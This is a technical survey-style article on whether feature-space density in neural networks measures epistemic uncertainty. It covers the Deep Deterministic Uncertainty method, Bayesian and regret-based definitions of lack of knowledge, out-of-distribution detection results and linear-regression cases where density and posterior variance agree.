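# Feature-space density as a measure of what a model or agent does not know

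## How feature density came to stand for lack of knowledge

Feature density is a score for how familiar an input is to a trained neural network. The network turns every input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how densely the training examples' lists cluster around that list. Since about 2020, some machine learning researchers have treated this score as an estimate of what the network does not know. They give a prediction some trust if many training examples lie close to the input, and they count the input as unknown if almost none do. The method is appealing partly because it needs only one network and one extra pass through its training data.

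### Features, densities and two kinds of uncertainty

Most of this research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from training data, which are inputs labelled with the right answer. For example, CIFAR-10, a dataset often used in this research, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, each with one of ten labels such as "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels.

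All the layers but the last turn the photograph x into a vector z of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called its features. This function is the feature map, written z = f(x). The last layer computes a score for each class from the features, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. Density methods usually take z from the layer just before the output. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a paper on selecting test inputs for neural networks, adopts this choice as common practice. The network learns its features during training, which tends to put inputs of the same class close together even when their pixels have little in common.

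A density model is a formula that gives each location a number, large where the points used to fit it are close together and small where they are sparse. The simplest is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only the points' mean and spread. For vectors, a covariance matrix replaces the spread and also describes which features rise and fall together. A density always totals one over the whole space, so it reflects how the points are distributed but not how many there were.

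The two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric, have fairly settled informal meanings. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, define epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, and it would remain even if the learner had the true probabilities. For example, the uncertainty about a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is aleatoric, because people will disagree about the label and ten thousand more digits like it will not settle the matter. If a network trained only on digits is given a photograph of a shirt, its uncertainty is epistemic, and training it on some labelled shirts would remove that uncertainty. More exact definitions of lack of knowledge exist, but they do not all agree.

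### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, step by step

The older way to measure epistemic uncertainty compares many models. A Bayesian treatment keeps a distribution over all the parameter settings ω that remain plausible after training on the data D, and it splits the uncertainty of the averaged prediction in two:

H[Y | x, D] = I[Y; ω | x, D] + E[ H[Y | x, ω] ]

Here H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The last term, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, is the aleatoric part. The mutual information I is the remainder, and it is large when the plausible models make confident but different predictions. Nobody can compute I exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with a deep ensemble, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes as several networks with the same architecture and training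 data, differing only in their random seeds. Training and running five networks takes five times as much compute as one.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, aimed to get the same information from one network. Lee and colleagues had already fitted Gaussians to the features of a trained classifier in 2018, and Postels and colleagues had proposed feature density as an uncertainty measure in 2020. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that the 2018 method needed several additions to perform well, including tuning on examples of the unfamiliar data it was supposed to detect, and that the 2020 method performed poorly. They attributed these problems to the feature map. Their own method, DDU, has few parts and was published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023.

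The method starts with an ordinary classifier, trained as usual but with two design constraints. Residual connections add each layer's input back to its output, so that differences between inputs are preserved through the network. Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how far the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs.

Once training is over, one pass through the training set collects the feature vector of every example. For each class the method computes the mean and the covariance matrix of that class's vectors, and also the class's share of the data. There is nothing to optimise at this stage. The result is one Gaussian per class, and the density at any feature vector z is the weighted sum

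q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z | y)

where q(y) is the share of class y and q(z | y) the value of its Gaussian at z.

At test time, the network computes z for the new input. A low q(z) indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and the method treats the input as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it did not come from the distribution that produced the training data. If q(z) is high, the method treats the input as in-distribution and uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is high for an ambiguous input and low for a clear one. Mukhoti and colleagues set the cut-off for q(z) so that about 99% of the training examples lie above it.

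A small example shows how the two numbers measure different things. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a single feature, whose distribution in each class is Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 0 in one class and 6 in the other. Suppose also that the softmax layer has learned the correct odds between the classes.

| Feature value z | Log density, log q(z) | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
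| 0 (centre of the first class) | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 3 (midway between the classes) | −5.4 | 0.69, the maximum for two classes |
| 12 (far beyond the second class) | −19.6 | about 0 |

At 12 the softmax layer gives the second class a probability of almost 1, because 12 is so much nearer to 6 than to 0. Only the density shows that no training example was near 12, which is the reason to compute it. The density is harder to interpret at the midpoint, 3, where it is −5.4. The 99% cut-off here is about −4.9, so the method would label an input at 3 as unknown, even though the input is ambiguous and more data from the same source would leave its density unchanged. With real features, the effect depends on how common ambiguous inputs are in training, because the fitted Gaussians widen to cover them when there are many.

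Mukhoti and colleagues use separate estimators for ambiguity and lack of knowledge because neither the softmax entropy nor the Gaussians can measure both well. Separately trained networks agree about ambiguous inputs inside the training data, but outside it each extrapolates differently, so a single network's entropy there can be high, low or anything between. Ensembles use this disagreement as their signal. The Gaussians give worse class probabilities than the softmax layer. On CIFAR-10 the two classified almost equally well, but the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 4.1% for the Gaussians and 2.2% for the softmax layer.

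### From an unseen point to a proxy

The reasoning that links density to epistemic uncertainty takes up about a paragraph of the paper. Laid out, it runs:

1. Epistemic uncertainty at an input is high when the model has not met the input before, and it falls when the input joins the training set and the model updates.
2. Feature density is low at an input unlike the training data, and it rises when the input joins the training set.
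3. Low feature density can therefore serve as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, on condition that the feature map keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

The opening premise comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), and Mukhoti and colleagues use it as their definition. It specifies how the quantity behaves but not what it is. They note that the mutual information of an ensemble behaves the same way, and they treat both it and feature density as surrogates for the quantity.

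The claim about density is right about the direction of the change, but the size depends on the density model. If each class in the small example has a hundred training points, adding one point at 12 with the second class's label raises the log density there from −19.6 to about −15. That is still far below the cut-off, because one point added to a hundred barely changes the fitted Gaussian. The density would rise more under a model that follows the data more closely. A real network would also be retrained, which would shift its features.

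The condition on the feature map is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which the network maps inputs unlike the training data onto the features of ordinary training examples. No density model can separate inputs that the feature map has merged. Residual connections and spectral normalisation are used to prevent collapse by making the feature map roughly preserve distances between inputs.

The paper calls feature-space density a "proxy" for epistemic uncertainty, but Andreas Kirsch, one of its two lead authors, summarised the claim more strongly in a working note of March 2021, writing that epistemic uncertainty can be equated with the density of samples in feature space (Kirsch, 2021). Most later users have adopted the stronger wording, though not necessarily the stronger claim.

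### The evidence of 2021

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the argument most directly by checking whether density rises as training data accumulate. For this test they built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes the standard MNIST handwritten digits with an equal number of artificial ones. A generative model made each artificial image by blending two digits, so more than one label is plausible. When they trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the average log density of the test images rose from −2.7 × 10^14 to −7.9 × 10^13 to −1,279. With 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10, it rose from −1,715 to −1,290 to −325. The softmax entropy showed no steady trend on either dataset, as one would expect of a quantity that more data cannot reduce.

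The very large figures at the start of the Dirty-MNIST series are somewhat suspect. One per cent of that dataset is 1,200 images, or about 120 per class, and a standard ResNet-18, the type of network in this test, has 512 features. A covariance matrix fitted to 120 points in 512 dimensions has no spread in most directions, so nearly any new image gets an extremely small density. Part of the rise in density probably occurs because the Gaussian becomes possible to fit as images are added. The CIFAR-10 series is better evidence because it begins at about 500 images per class. Even there, more points do not in themselves raise the density, because it integrates to one however many points there are. The rise must come from a better fit or from features that place the test images closer to the training images.

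The same experiment compared density with the mutual information of a five-network ensemble trained on the same subsets. The correlation between the ensemble's mutual information and the negative log density was 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is over only three pairs of averages, one per training-set size, and can be reproduced from the averages in the paper. The correlations show that mutual information and negative log density both fall as the training set grows. They don't show whether the two rank individual inputs in the same order, which is what matters for decisions about a particular input.

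Active learning gave feature density a more practical test. In active learning, a model is trained on a few labelled examples, then repeatedly selects more for a person to label and is retrained after each round. The most useful examples are those the model can learn from, so epistemic uncertainty seems the right guide for selecting them. On MNIST, the runs began with 20 labelled images and added five at a time. A single network reached 90% accuracy with 160 labelled images when it selected by feature density, and with 245 when it selected by softmax entropy. Three-network ensembles needed 155 when selecting by mutual information and 185 when selecting by the entropy of the averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10, feature density was again competitive with the ensembles.

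Density's advantage over softmax entropy grew when Mukhoti and colleagues filled the pool of candidates for labelling with ambiguous digits, sixty for every clear one. Choosing images by density brought the network to 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while choosing by softmax entropy never got it much above 50%. Entropy selects the ambiguous images, whose labels are close to random. This is good evidence that density and softmax entropy measure different things, and that density is largely unaffected by ambiguity when ambiguous examples are well represented in training.

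Good results in active learning are weaker evidence that density measures epistemic uncertainty than the motivation for the test suggests. Hofman and colleagues later ran a wide range of uncertainty methods on two tabular datasets and CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, no method beat a plain network that picked the inputs whose top two classes were closest in probability, and most did not beat random choice. Across the methods, total uncertainty did at least as well as the epistemic part alone. They note that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of choosing inputs by it.

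The method became known for its results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The test mixes held-out images from the training distribution with images from another dataset and scores each method by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used three outside datasets: SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contain everyday objects and animals. The figures are averages over 25 runs.

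| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density, one network (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy of the average, five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

One network with a density model matched an ensemble of five, though the ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 96.6% against 96.0%. Removing spectral normalisation lowered the density score on SVHN to 0.961 and lowered it by less than half a percentage point on the other two datasets, so most of the benefit on this architecture came from elsewhere. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the density score clearly beat the ensemble on SVHN, with 0.875 against 0.795 for the better of the ensemble's two measures, and narrowly beat it on Tiny-ImageNet.

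Mukhoti and colleagues reason that a model should have higher epistemic uncertainty on OOD data because it has not trained on that data. But the label "OOD" records only which dataset an image came from. Most of the OOD images also have no right answer among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the network is bound to get almost every unusual input in the test wrong. A score for unusualness and a score for lack of knowledge would both do well on this benchmark, so the results do not show which of the two a feature-density score captures.

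The ensemble is not a neutral standard of comparison either. In the same March 2021 note, Kirsch hypothesized that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is not, in general, a useful measure for OOD detection. He considered an ensemble whose members get better at giving even probabilities to OOD inputs, which is how a classifier should respond on one influential account. The members would then all agree, and the disagreement that is supposed to reveal OOD inputs would disappear.

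### The reading spreads

By 2026, density had become one of the standard ways to quantify epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists DDU among the methods that need a single network and a single pass. It matches feature density to epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy to aleatoric uncertainty without further comment. It does repeat a warning from Postels and colleagues (2022) that the reliability of such estimates is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

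Some papers interpret density scores more cautiously. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, a 2026 paper on labelling laser-scanned 3D scenes, applies a class-wise density score to hand-specified geometric features. It describes the score as a density-based proxy, not a Bayesian posterior, that measures how atypical a point's local geometry is relative to the training data. It still uses the word "epistemic", arguing that in practice the term amounts to atypicality when a model moves to a new place. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) instead describes DDU as representing uncertainty in the input space, by sorting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, while its predictions remain the softmax probabilities of an ordinary network.

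*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, which map pictures and text into one shared feature space, and tries to supply the missing derivation. It starts from a Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty, the amount by which an input's feature vector would vary across plausible parameter settings, and connects it to density in three steps. First, high variation goes with high sensitivity of the features to the parameters, which the paper derives under a standard approximation. Second, low sensitivity goes with dense regions of the input data, but the condition the paper proves holds only on average over the data, not at each input. Third, density among inputs carries over to density among features, which the paper adopts as an empirical assumption because a proof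 remains an open problem. A conclusion about a particular input would need all three steps to hold for that input.

Broader tests have since started to distinguish abilities that the 2021 experiments did not separate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison of fifteen methods on one dataset. DDU came second at detecting inputs far from the training data but eleventh in active learning. It came last on regret, the gap between the model's expected loss at an input and that of the best possible predictor, and on selective prediction, where a model may decline inputs on which it is predicted to do badly. This does not settle the matter, but it is at least a warning that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be poor at identifying the inputs on which the model does badly.

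The argument's opening premise states a property of epistemic uncertainty that other quantities can share. For example, a lookup list could return 1 for any input absent from the training set and 0 for any input in it. Its value is high at an unseen input and drops when that input joins the training set, as the definition requires. But it returns the same 1 for a new photograph of a cat that the classifier labels correctly and for a photograph of a house number that the classifier cannot label at all. Feature density is much more refined than the list because it reflects degrees of resemblance to the training data. The 2021 argument does not establish whether those degrees track how well the training data determine the right answer for an input, or only how ordinary the input looks.

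## What "lack of knowledge" can mean

Whether feature density tracks a model's lack of knowledge depends on how that lack is defined. Researchers use at least four precise definitions: posterior variance, mutual information, regret and a density ratio. The first three concern the prediction at an input, while the density ratio concerns only the input itself.

### Four definitions

The definitions share one setup. A learner has training data D and a family of candidate models, one for each parameter setting ω. The model with setting ω gives label y the probability p_ω(y | x) at input x. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the settings, updates it on D to get the posterior, and predicts with p̄(y | x), the average of p_ω(y | x) over the posterior. The true probabilities are p*(y | x), and a loss function scores each prediction against the actual label.

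Posterior variance applies most naturally to numerical labels, such as house prices. Let μ_ω(x) be the average label that setting ω predicts at x, and let μ̄(x) be the mean of μ_ω(x) over the posterior. Then

V(x) = E_ω[ (μ_ω(x) − μ̄(x))² ]

where E_ω is an average over the posterior. V(x) is zero when all plausible settings predict the same average label, however widely the individual labels scatter around it.

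Mutual information, which the Bayesian split of uncertainty obtains by subtracting one entropy from another, can also be written as

I[Y; ω | x, D] = E_ω[ KL(p_ω ‖ p̄) ]

Here KL(p ‖ r) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y) / r(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. Suppose two equally plausible settings remain, and one gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and the mutual information is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If both settings give 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because seeing the label would not help distinguish the settings.

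Regret compares the learner with the best possible predictor. Let T(x) be the expected loss of the learner's prediction at x when labels follow p*, and let A(x) be the expected loss of someone who knows p* and predicts as well as possible. The regret is

R(x) = T(x) − A(x)

A(x) is the aleatoric part. Nobody can compute R(x) from the training data, since it depends on p*. A Bayesian learner can compute the expected value of R(x) by treating each ω as the truth and averaging over the posterior. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) uses this expected regret as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

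The density ratio is

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where p_id is the density that the training inputs come from and p_ood is the density of some other source. Feature density is a simplified version. It applies to the features z, and because nobody knows the other source in advance, it treats p_ood as constant. This makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates. If a feature z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all its values have the same density. Over that range z² carries the same information, but its density is highest near 0 and lowest at 1. The ratio does not have this problem, because changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

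### Two of the measures are expected regrets

For a Bayesian learner, posterior variance is the expected regret under squared loss. If ω is the true setting, predicting c has an expected loss of the noise variance plus (c − μ_ω(x))². The best prediction is μ_ω(x), which leaves only the noise variance. The Bayesian learner predicts μ̄(x), so its regret is (μ̄(x) − μ_ω(x))², and averaging this over the posterior gives V(x).

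Mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. If ω is the truth, the expected loss is H(p_ω) + KL(p_ω ‖ p̄) for predicting p̄ and H(p_ω) for predicting p_ω, where H is entropy. The regret is the difference between these losses, KL(p_ω ‖ p̄), and its average over the posterior is the mutual information.

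Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, build a family of epistemic measures from different losses. Each measure is the loss that the learner could expect to avoid by finding out the true probabilities. Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the measure is zero whenever all plausible settings give the same most probable class, even if they give it different probabilities.

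The choice of loss can reverse which of two inputs has the higher regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám et al.) gives the example of an image that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a model that gives "cat" only 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and zero under zero-one loss, because the model still picks the more probable class. If the image is instead a cat with probability 0.55 and the model gives "cat" 0.45, the log-loss regret is only 0.02 nats, but the zero-one regret is 0.10 because the model picks the less probable class.

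The identities hold exactly only if the learner predicts with the Bayesian average and one of its settings is the true one. If someone fits straight lines to data that follow a curve, the posterior settles on the best-fitting line with enough data. The posterior variance then goes to zero, but the regret stays above zero wherever the line misses the curve, so a Bayesian measure can be very low at an input where the model predicts badly.

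When one of the settings is the truth, the regret disappears with enough data. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) treats the minimum epistemic uncertainty of a whole learning problem as the lowest expected loss attainable by learning from n examples, minus the lowest attainable by someone who knows the parameters. Under log loss, this gap equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, averaged over inputs and datasets. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) gives an upper bound on it of order log n / n.

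The density ratio does not shrink as the training set grows. Suppose one input in ten thousand from some source is of a rare kind. A training set of ten thousand examples contains about one of them, and one of ten million contains about a thousand, which may be enough to learn from. The true density of the rare kind is the same in both cases.

Franc and Paplham work through an example in which every quantity has a formula. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so most of them lie between −2 and 2. The labels scatter around the line 0.5x + 1 with a noise variance of 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which is smallest at x = −8. Suppose someone knows all of this, and their loss is the squared error if they answer and 1 if they decline. Their best policy is to answer only where the noise variance is at most 1, which is between about −12.7 and −3.3. They would therefore decline almost every input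 that occurs.

A learner who has ten training examples and does not know the line is in a different position. Its expected regret at x is

s·x² + 2c·x + t

where s and t are the posterior variances of the slope and the intercept and c is their covariance. This is smallest near the middle of the data and grows in both directions away from it. A rule that declines when expected regret exceeds 1 therefore answers the ordinary inputs that the informed person declined, and declines inputs far from the data. In this model expected regret and unfamiliarity rise together, but that comes from fitting a straight line and does not follow from the definition of regret.

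### The best score for each task

Researchers usually judge epistemic measures by how well they perform on some task. Paplhám and colleagues give the best possible score for each common task, and these scores differ even when everything about the problem is known.

| Task | What it aims for | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Lowest average loss on the inputs the model answers | T(x), the total expected loss |
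| Epistemic reject option | Lowest average regret on the inputs the model answers | R(x), the regret |
| Active learning | Lowest loss after labelling one more input and retraining | Expected error reduction |
| OOD detection | Separating two sources of inputs | p_ood(x) / p_id(x) |

In selective prediction, declining an input removes its whole expected loss, including the part due to noise, so the model should decline the inputs where T(x) is largest. With an epistemic reject option, the model's loss on an input is its regret if it answers and a fixed penalty δ if it declines. The total loss is a sum over inputs, so the best rule is to decline each input whose regret is above δ. Franc and Paplham prove the version that a learner can use, which replaces the unknown true regret with the expected regret.

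The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that the best score for OOD detection is the density ratio between ordinary inputs and inputs from the other source. Among all detectors that wrongly flag the same share of ordinary inputs, one that thresholds this ratio catches the most inputs from the other source. Ranking inputs by the ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. The ratio does not depend on labels or a loss function.

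Active learning needs a score that looks beyond the input itself. Expected error reduction is

EER(x) = E_y[ average over x′ of ( R(x′) before − R(x′) after ) ]

where "before" and "after" refer to retraining on x with its label y, and x′ runs over the inputs that the model will face. The aleatoric part cancels, because retraining does not change the noise. An input can have a large regret of its own and a tiny EER if the model will rarely meet anything like it. Paplhám and colleagues checked this on image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture, which allowed them to estimate the true regret. Choosing pictures by their regret did no better than choosing at random on most of those datasets. If the aim is to learn the parameters and not to reduce the loss, the best score for a single label is the mutual information, which equals expected regret only under log loss.

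Someone may also want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on the answered inputs, and to answer as many inputs as possible within those limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule then declines an input when

(1 − λ)·A(x) + λ·R(x) > τ

for some weight λ between 1/2 and 1 and some cut-off τ. The argument attaches a price to each limit. Let a be the price of a unit of expected loss and b the price of a unit of regret. Answering x costs a·T(x) + b·R(x), and since T(x) = A(x) + R(x), this equals a·A(x) + (a + b)·R(x). The best rule answers every input whose cost is below a fixed level. Dividing by 2a + b makes the weights add up to one and gives λ = (a + b)/(2a + b).

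The weight on regret, λ, is at least 1/2 because regret is part of the loss and so counts toward both limits. If only the limit on loss matters, b is zero and λ is 1/2, which is selective prediction. If only the limit on regret matters, a is zero and λ is 1, which is the epistemic reject option. The theorem assumes that the weighted sum varies continuously across inputs. This assumption fails under zero-one loss, where regret is zero whenever the model picks the most probable class. The best rule may then have to answer a random share of the tied inputs.

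### Two examples where the scores disagree

Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with two images. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the classifier correctly gives the two equal probabilities. The second is certainly a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55.

| Image | Aleatoric part A | Regret R | Total T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, predicted correctly | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
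| Certain cat, predicted at 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The losses are log losses in nats. Selective prediction declines the ambiguous image first, and the epistemic reject option declines the cat first. Under the weighted rule, the order switches when λ passes about 0.54, so a light extra weight on regret is enough to change which image the model should decline first. The numbers in the table do not determine the feature density of either image. If the cat has an unusual pose and the ambiguous image is of a common kind, density ranks the two images in the same order as regret. If the cat is ordinary but the classifier has learned it badly, density may rank them in the same order as total loss instead.

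Their other example has a single input between 0.01 and 1 and a numerical label. They constructed it so that they knew the true function, the noise and the training density, and the fitted model could represent the truth. Near 0.01 the function oscillates rapidly and there is little noise. Around 0.4 they cut the training density to 2%. Towards 1 the function changes slowly and there is a lot of noise. They fitted a Bayesian regression to fifty training points and, for each task, marked the fifth of the input range where the best score for that task was highest.

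Selective prediction marks the noisy region. The density ratio marks where training data are sparse, and regret marks where the fitted curve is far from the true one. The two versions of active learning each mark where a new label would help most, but they mark different places. Selective prediction and regret share about 41% of their marked inputs, but selective prediction shares at most 2% with any other score. No other pair shares more than about 52%.

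Every score in the example is exact, so none of this disagreement comes from poor estimates. But the example was built to make the scores disagree, so it doesn't show how often they differ in practice. On most of the real datasets in their benchmark of fourteen methods, total loss and regret ranked the images in much the same order. OOD detection and regret agreed much less about which methods were best.

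### What density leaves out

The input density, p_id(x), does not use labels. Feature density uses some label information, through the learned features and the per-class Gaussians, but it does not use the model's predictions. If someone scrambled the last-layer weights of a trained classifier, every input would keep the same feature vector and therefore the same feature density, but the predictions would become useless and the regret would be large almost everywhere.

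Density does not depend on the loss either. For the two cat images with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.55, the order of the regrets under log loss is the reverse of their order under zero-one loss. A density score gives the images a single order, so it can match at most one of these.

A simple model shows what density would need in order to match regret. Suppose a model predicts at x by averaging the labels of the k training examples within a fixed distance of x, and that these labels have noise variance σ². Under squared loss the expected regret is

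σ²/k + b²

where b is the error that comes from using neighbours whose true average labels differ from the one at x. Density measures k, relative to the size of the training set. It contains nothing about σ² or b. With 100 neighbours and a noise variance of 4, the first term is 0.04. With four neighbours and a noise variance of 0.01, it is 0.0025. If b is negligible in both places, the sparse one has a sixteenth of the regret.

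In this model, ranking inputs by density matches ranking them by regret if the noise is the same everywhere and b is no larger where the data are dense. Counting the training inputs cannot confirm these assumptions about the task. For feature density, they would have to hold for distances between features, which is more plausible than for distances between pixels because training puts inputs with the same label close together. A real network does not predict by averaging neighbours, so its regret also depends on how well it has fitted the data.

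However, some evidence suggests that regret and unfamiliarity often go together. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their epistemic measures could detect images from other datasets. With an ensemble, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.860 on CIFAR-100 and 0.872 on SVHN, while the zero-one measure reached 0.762 and 0.776. Expected regret can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs fairly well, probably because plausible models tend to disagree where they have no data. The researchers warn that the ranking of measures depends on how the tester constructs the unfamiliar inputs. A density score can stand in for regret only if the model is uncertain about each unfamiliar input, and being uncertain about most of them does not guarantee this.

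### Density as the definition

Some researchers reject the premise that epistemic uncertainty has to concern the prediction. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, start from the probability density of a training example, which is a product:

p_in(x, y) = p_in(y | x) · p_in(x)

Aleatoric uncertainty can be defined by p_in(y | x) and epistemic uncertainty by the input density p_in(x), so that an atypical input has high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a classifier has learned to tell cows from camels, a photograph of one of the animals that is too blurry to identify has high aleatoric uncertainty, and a photograph of a screwdriver has high epistemic uncertainty. Under this definition, low input density is epistemic uncertainty without further argument.

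Neither "cow" nor "camel" is a correct label for the screwdriver, so there are no true probabilities over the two classes, and regret measured against them is undefined. Density still gives a useful signal in this case. Unlike the Bayesian measures, it also does not assume that one of the plausible models is right.

Their reason for calling density epistemic is weaker. They argue that collecting new training data around x reduces the uncertainty, the same property the 2021 argument for feature density started from. But p_in(x) is a fixed property of the source, so drawing more examples from it leaves p_in(x) unchanged. It rises only if someone deliberately changes what they collect. The new examples also need labels to improve the prediction. A thousand unlabelled photographs of an unusual animal would raise the density around it. Under the common assumption, which Xu and Raginsky describe,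 that the input distribution is independent of the model's parameters, those photographs would teach a Bayesian learner nothing about the animal's label. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz phrase the missing knowledge as "What is x like?", and a learner can know that without knowing what label x should have.

The two definitions also give different results for a rare breed of cow that every plausible model labels correctly. Its epistemic uncertainty is high if density defines the term and close to zero if regret does. The usual recipe, which Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call reject-or-classify, declines every input whose epistemic score is above a cut-off, commonly the level that 5% of ordinary validation inputs exceed. They object that this can reject inputs that are easy to classify. Their own method relabels those 5% as an extra class, "none of the above", and learns a function that turns the epistemic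 score into a score for that class. This score goes into the softmax with the scores for "cow" and "camel", so the rare cow can keep its label if the classifier's score for "cow" is high enough.

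## When density and Bayesian uncertainty agree

In some simple models, a density score ranks inputs in the same order as posterior variance, which is a Bayesian learner's expected regret under squared loss. The score therefore measures lack of knowledge in these models. This agreement depends on assumptions about the hypotheses, the label noise and the features that a neural network may not satisfy.

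### Counting labels in a table

Suppose the input is one of the twelve months and the label is whether it rained on some day of that month. The learner estimates the probability of rain separately for each month, so labels from May have no effect on the estimate for June. A standard prior for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a and b act like imaginary earlier labels. After n real labels for a month, s of them "rain", the posterior has mean m = (a + s) / (a + b + n) and variance

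V = m(1 − m) / (a + b + n + 1)

Since m(1 − m) is never more than 1/4, V goes to zero as the count n grows. The density of the training data at a month is n divided by the size of the training set, so months with a higher density have a lower variance, provided their labels are about equally mixed.

A new label lowers the variance on average over the labels the learner expects to see, but a particular label can raise it. Under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), a month with no labels has a variance of 0.083. Thirty labels split evenly between rain and no rain bring it down to 0.0076. Ten labels that are all "rain" bring it down further, to 0.0059, so the month with a third as many labels is better known. One dry day after those ten rainy days raises the variance to 0.0093.

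### Linear regression and one shared Gaussian

Linear regression gives an exact match. The model is y = a + wᵀz + noise, where z is the feature vector and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere. Assume that the feature map is fixed and that the prior on a and w is flat. Let z̄ be the mean of the n training feature vectors and S their covariance matrix, and rewrite the model as

y = c + wᵀ(z − z̄) + noise

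so that c is the prediction at the mean. The posterior variance of c is σ²/n, and the posterior covariance of w is (σ²/n)·S⁻¹. The errors in c and w are independent because the centred features sum to zero over the training set. Their variances therefore add up, and the variance of the prediction at z is

V(z) = (σ²/n) · (1 + M²(z)), with M²(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − z̄)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z is from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between features. A Gaussian fitted to the same feature vectors has the log density log q(z) = log q(z̄) − M²(z)/2. Solving this for M² gives

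V(z) = (σ²/n) · (1 + 2[log q(z̄) − log q(z)])

The variance always rises as the log density falls, so the two rank all inputs identically. The labels affect the result only through σ². The density has to be a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, whereas DDU fits one to each class.

Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, derived a related result for a model without an intercept and with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The density there is a Gaussian centred at zero, and the prior adds to its covariance. They generalised this into a requirement that a model's predictive variance be proportional to the energy of the input, which is its negative log density up to a constant, and built neural network layers that add noise in this proportion. In their experiments on standard regression datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these layers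 did better than several common Bayesian methods. In linear regression the link between variance and density follows from Bayes' rule, but Park and Blei imposed it on deep networks.

### Models that rely on nearby data

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at x and x′. The most common choice, the RBF kernel, is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²). Under this kernel, the values at two inputs are almost equal if the inputs are much closer than the length scale l, and almost unrelated if they are many length scales apart. The posterior variance is

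V(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

where k_x lists the covariances between x and the training inputs, K contains those among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data and the second is the amount that the data remove. As D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out, with the RBF kernel the second term is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. A kernel density estimate has the same form, so the variance is roughly a constant minus the density. This is only an analogy, because the weights change with x and with the dataset, and D'Angelo and Henning expect it to get much worse as the number of dimensions rises.

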